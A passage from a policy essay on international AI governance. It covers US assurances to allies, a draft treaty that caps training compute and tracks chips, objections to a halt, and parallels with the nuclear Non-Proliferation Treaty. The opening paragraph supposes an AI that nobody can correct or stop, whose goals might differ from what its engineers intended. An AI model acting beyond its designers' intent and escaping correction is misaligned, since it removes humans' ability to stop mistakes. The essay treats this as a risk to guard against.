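Nobody could then correct a mistake in the AI's design, so engineers would have to decide in advance whether economic sanctions count as interference, or whether the AI may destroy Chinese missiles aimed at Japan. If they got this wrong, or the AI turned out to have goals they didn't intend, nobody, including Americans, could stop it. Such an AI would reduce Denmark's risk of American coercion but increase everyone's risk from an accident.

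Compliance with the proposal would also be almost impossible to verify. Inspectors could watch a model's entire training and still not know whether some combination of people and other AI systems could later overpower it. The proposal compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

A weaker version that humans could undo seems more sensible. Allies could ask to see the rules that models used by the US government follow, and press for military AI that obeys international law. A president who wanted to attack an ally would have to retrain or replace the AI first, which would take time and involve people who might object or warn others. The same rules would also benefit Americans by making a coup harder.

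A US promise limited to treaty allies would not protect India or Nepal. There is good reason to doubt that the US would extend the promise to every country, because that would also protect Iran.

### A limit on everyone

The same proposal calls for middle powers to demand a pause or slowdown in AI development, though its author thinks the United States might refuse. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a halt that could last decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building AI far smarter than humans.

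The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a new model:

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Ban |

The treaty's upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. South Korea's A.X K1 took about twice as much computing as the treaty would allow, by the rough estimate given earlier. Existing models could stay in use.

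To enforce the limits, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory onward, and keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. If each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden group would pose little threat at first.

But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about half a chip after three years to give the same protection. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise argues that controlling chips alone would not limit progress in data and algorithms.

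Inspectors would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. In 2025, before AI did a large share of AI research, Scher and colleagues estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the necessary skills, few enough to keep track of. Inspectors can't interview people about work that a model did, so they would now have to monitor inference as well as training. The draft agreement was meant to avoid the need to monitor inference.

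The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and could add countries with significant power or influence over AI development. The Netherlands and South Korea might get seats because of their role in the chip supply chain, but Nepal would not. Countries that broke the rules or stayed outside the agreement would first face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means, possibly including sabotage or even military strikes. Ordinary members would have to trust the United States and China to use this power fairly.

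Leicht objects that a halt would hurt the United States more than China. He argues that American strategy is a huge bet on very advanced AI, while China is catching up in chipmaking and is good at putting existing AI to use, and could continue both during a halt. He thinks Washington would almost never agree, and that getting China to offset the difference with concessions would be harder still. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead and that the political will doesn't exist yet. They think minds would change if leaders took the danger of extinction seriously.

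The objection is a strong reason to doubt that the United States will agree to a halt, but a weaker reason for other countries not to want one. Nepal has no stake in the American lead and would suffer from a global disaster like everyone else. Japan has more reason to hesitate, because a halt that helped China catch up could weaken the US forces that protect Japan.

Leicht prefers a ban on closed loops in which AI improves AI without human involvement. This would suit dependent countries quite well, because it would prohibit the loops that could turn a lag of months into one of years, while allowing ordinary progress to continue. But inspectors would struggle to distinguish a closed loop from a process in which a company's engineers approve the AI's work without reading it.

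A halt would not end dependence either. American companies would keep their closed models, and Moonshot could not legally train a better open-weight model to catch up, so the gap would stop growing but might never close. A ministry that ran Kimi K3 on 64 chips would also have to move the chips to a monitored site. Dependent countries would therefore have good reason to demand guaranteed access before joining.

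### Does the nuclear bargain fit?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of an AI treaty, borrows some of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's principles.

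The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, but its obligations on states without nuclear weapons are firmer than the promises made to them in return. Inspectors check whether Japan diverts uranium, while nobody can make the United States disarm or sell Japan a particular reactor. A country joining an AI treaty should therefore want its access to AI defined as precisely as its obligations.

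Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which eligible countries can buy if their supplier cuts them off for political reasons. A similar reserve for AI might hold the weights of a good model and release them to members during a cutoff. Releasing weights would be riskier than selling reactor fuel, which gets used up and needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb. Members could keep the weights indefinitely, and a model that can repair a bank's software can also attack it. The reserve would be safer if its staff ran the model and let members use it online, but this would require a large stock of chips, most of them American.

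Countries also have less to bargain with than they did in 1968. West Germany, Japan and Sweden could have built nuclear weapons, so their promises not to were valuable. The EU or South Korea could offer to give up an attempt at a frontier model, but Nepal could not build one, so its promise would be worth nothing.

Withdrawing from an AI treaty would also be more dangerous than withdrawing from the nuclear treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear treaty and tested its first bomb more than three years later. A country that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact could start a banned training run the same day. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down the chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.
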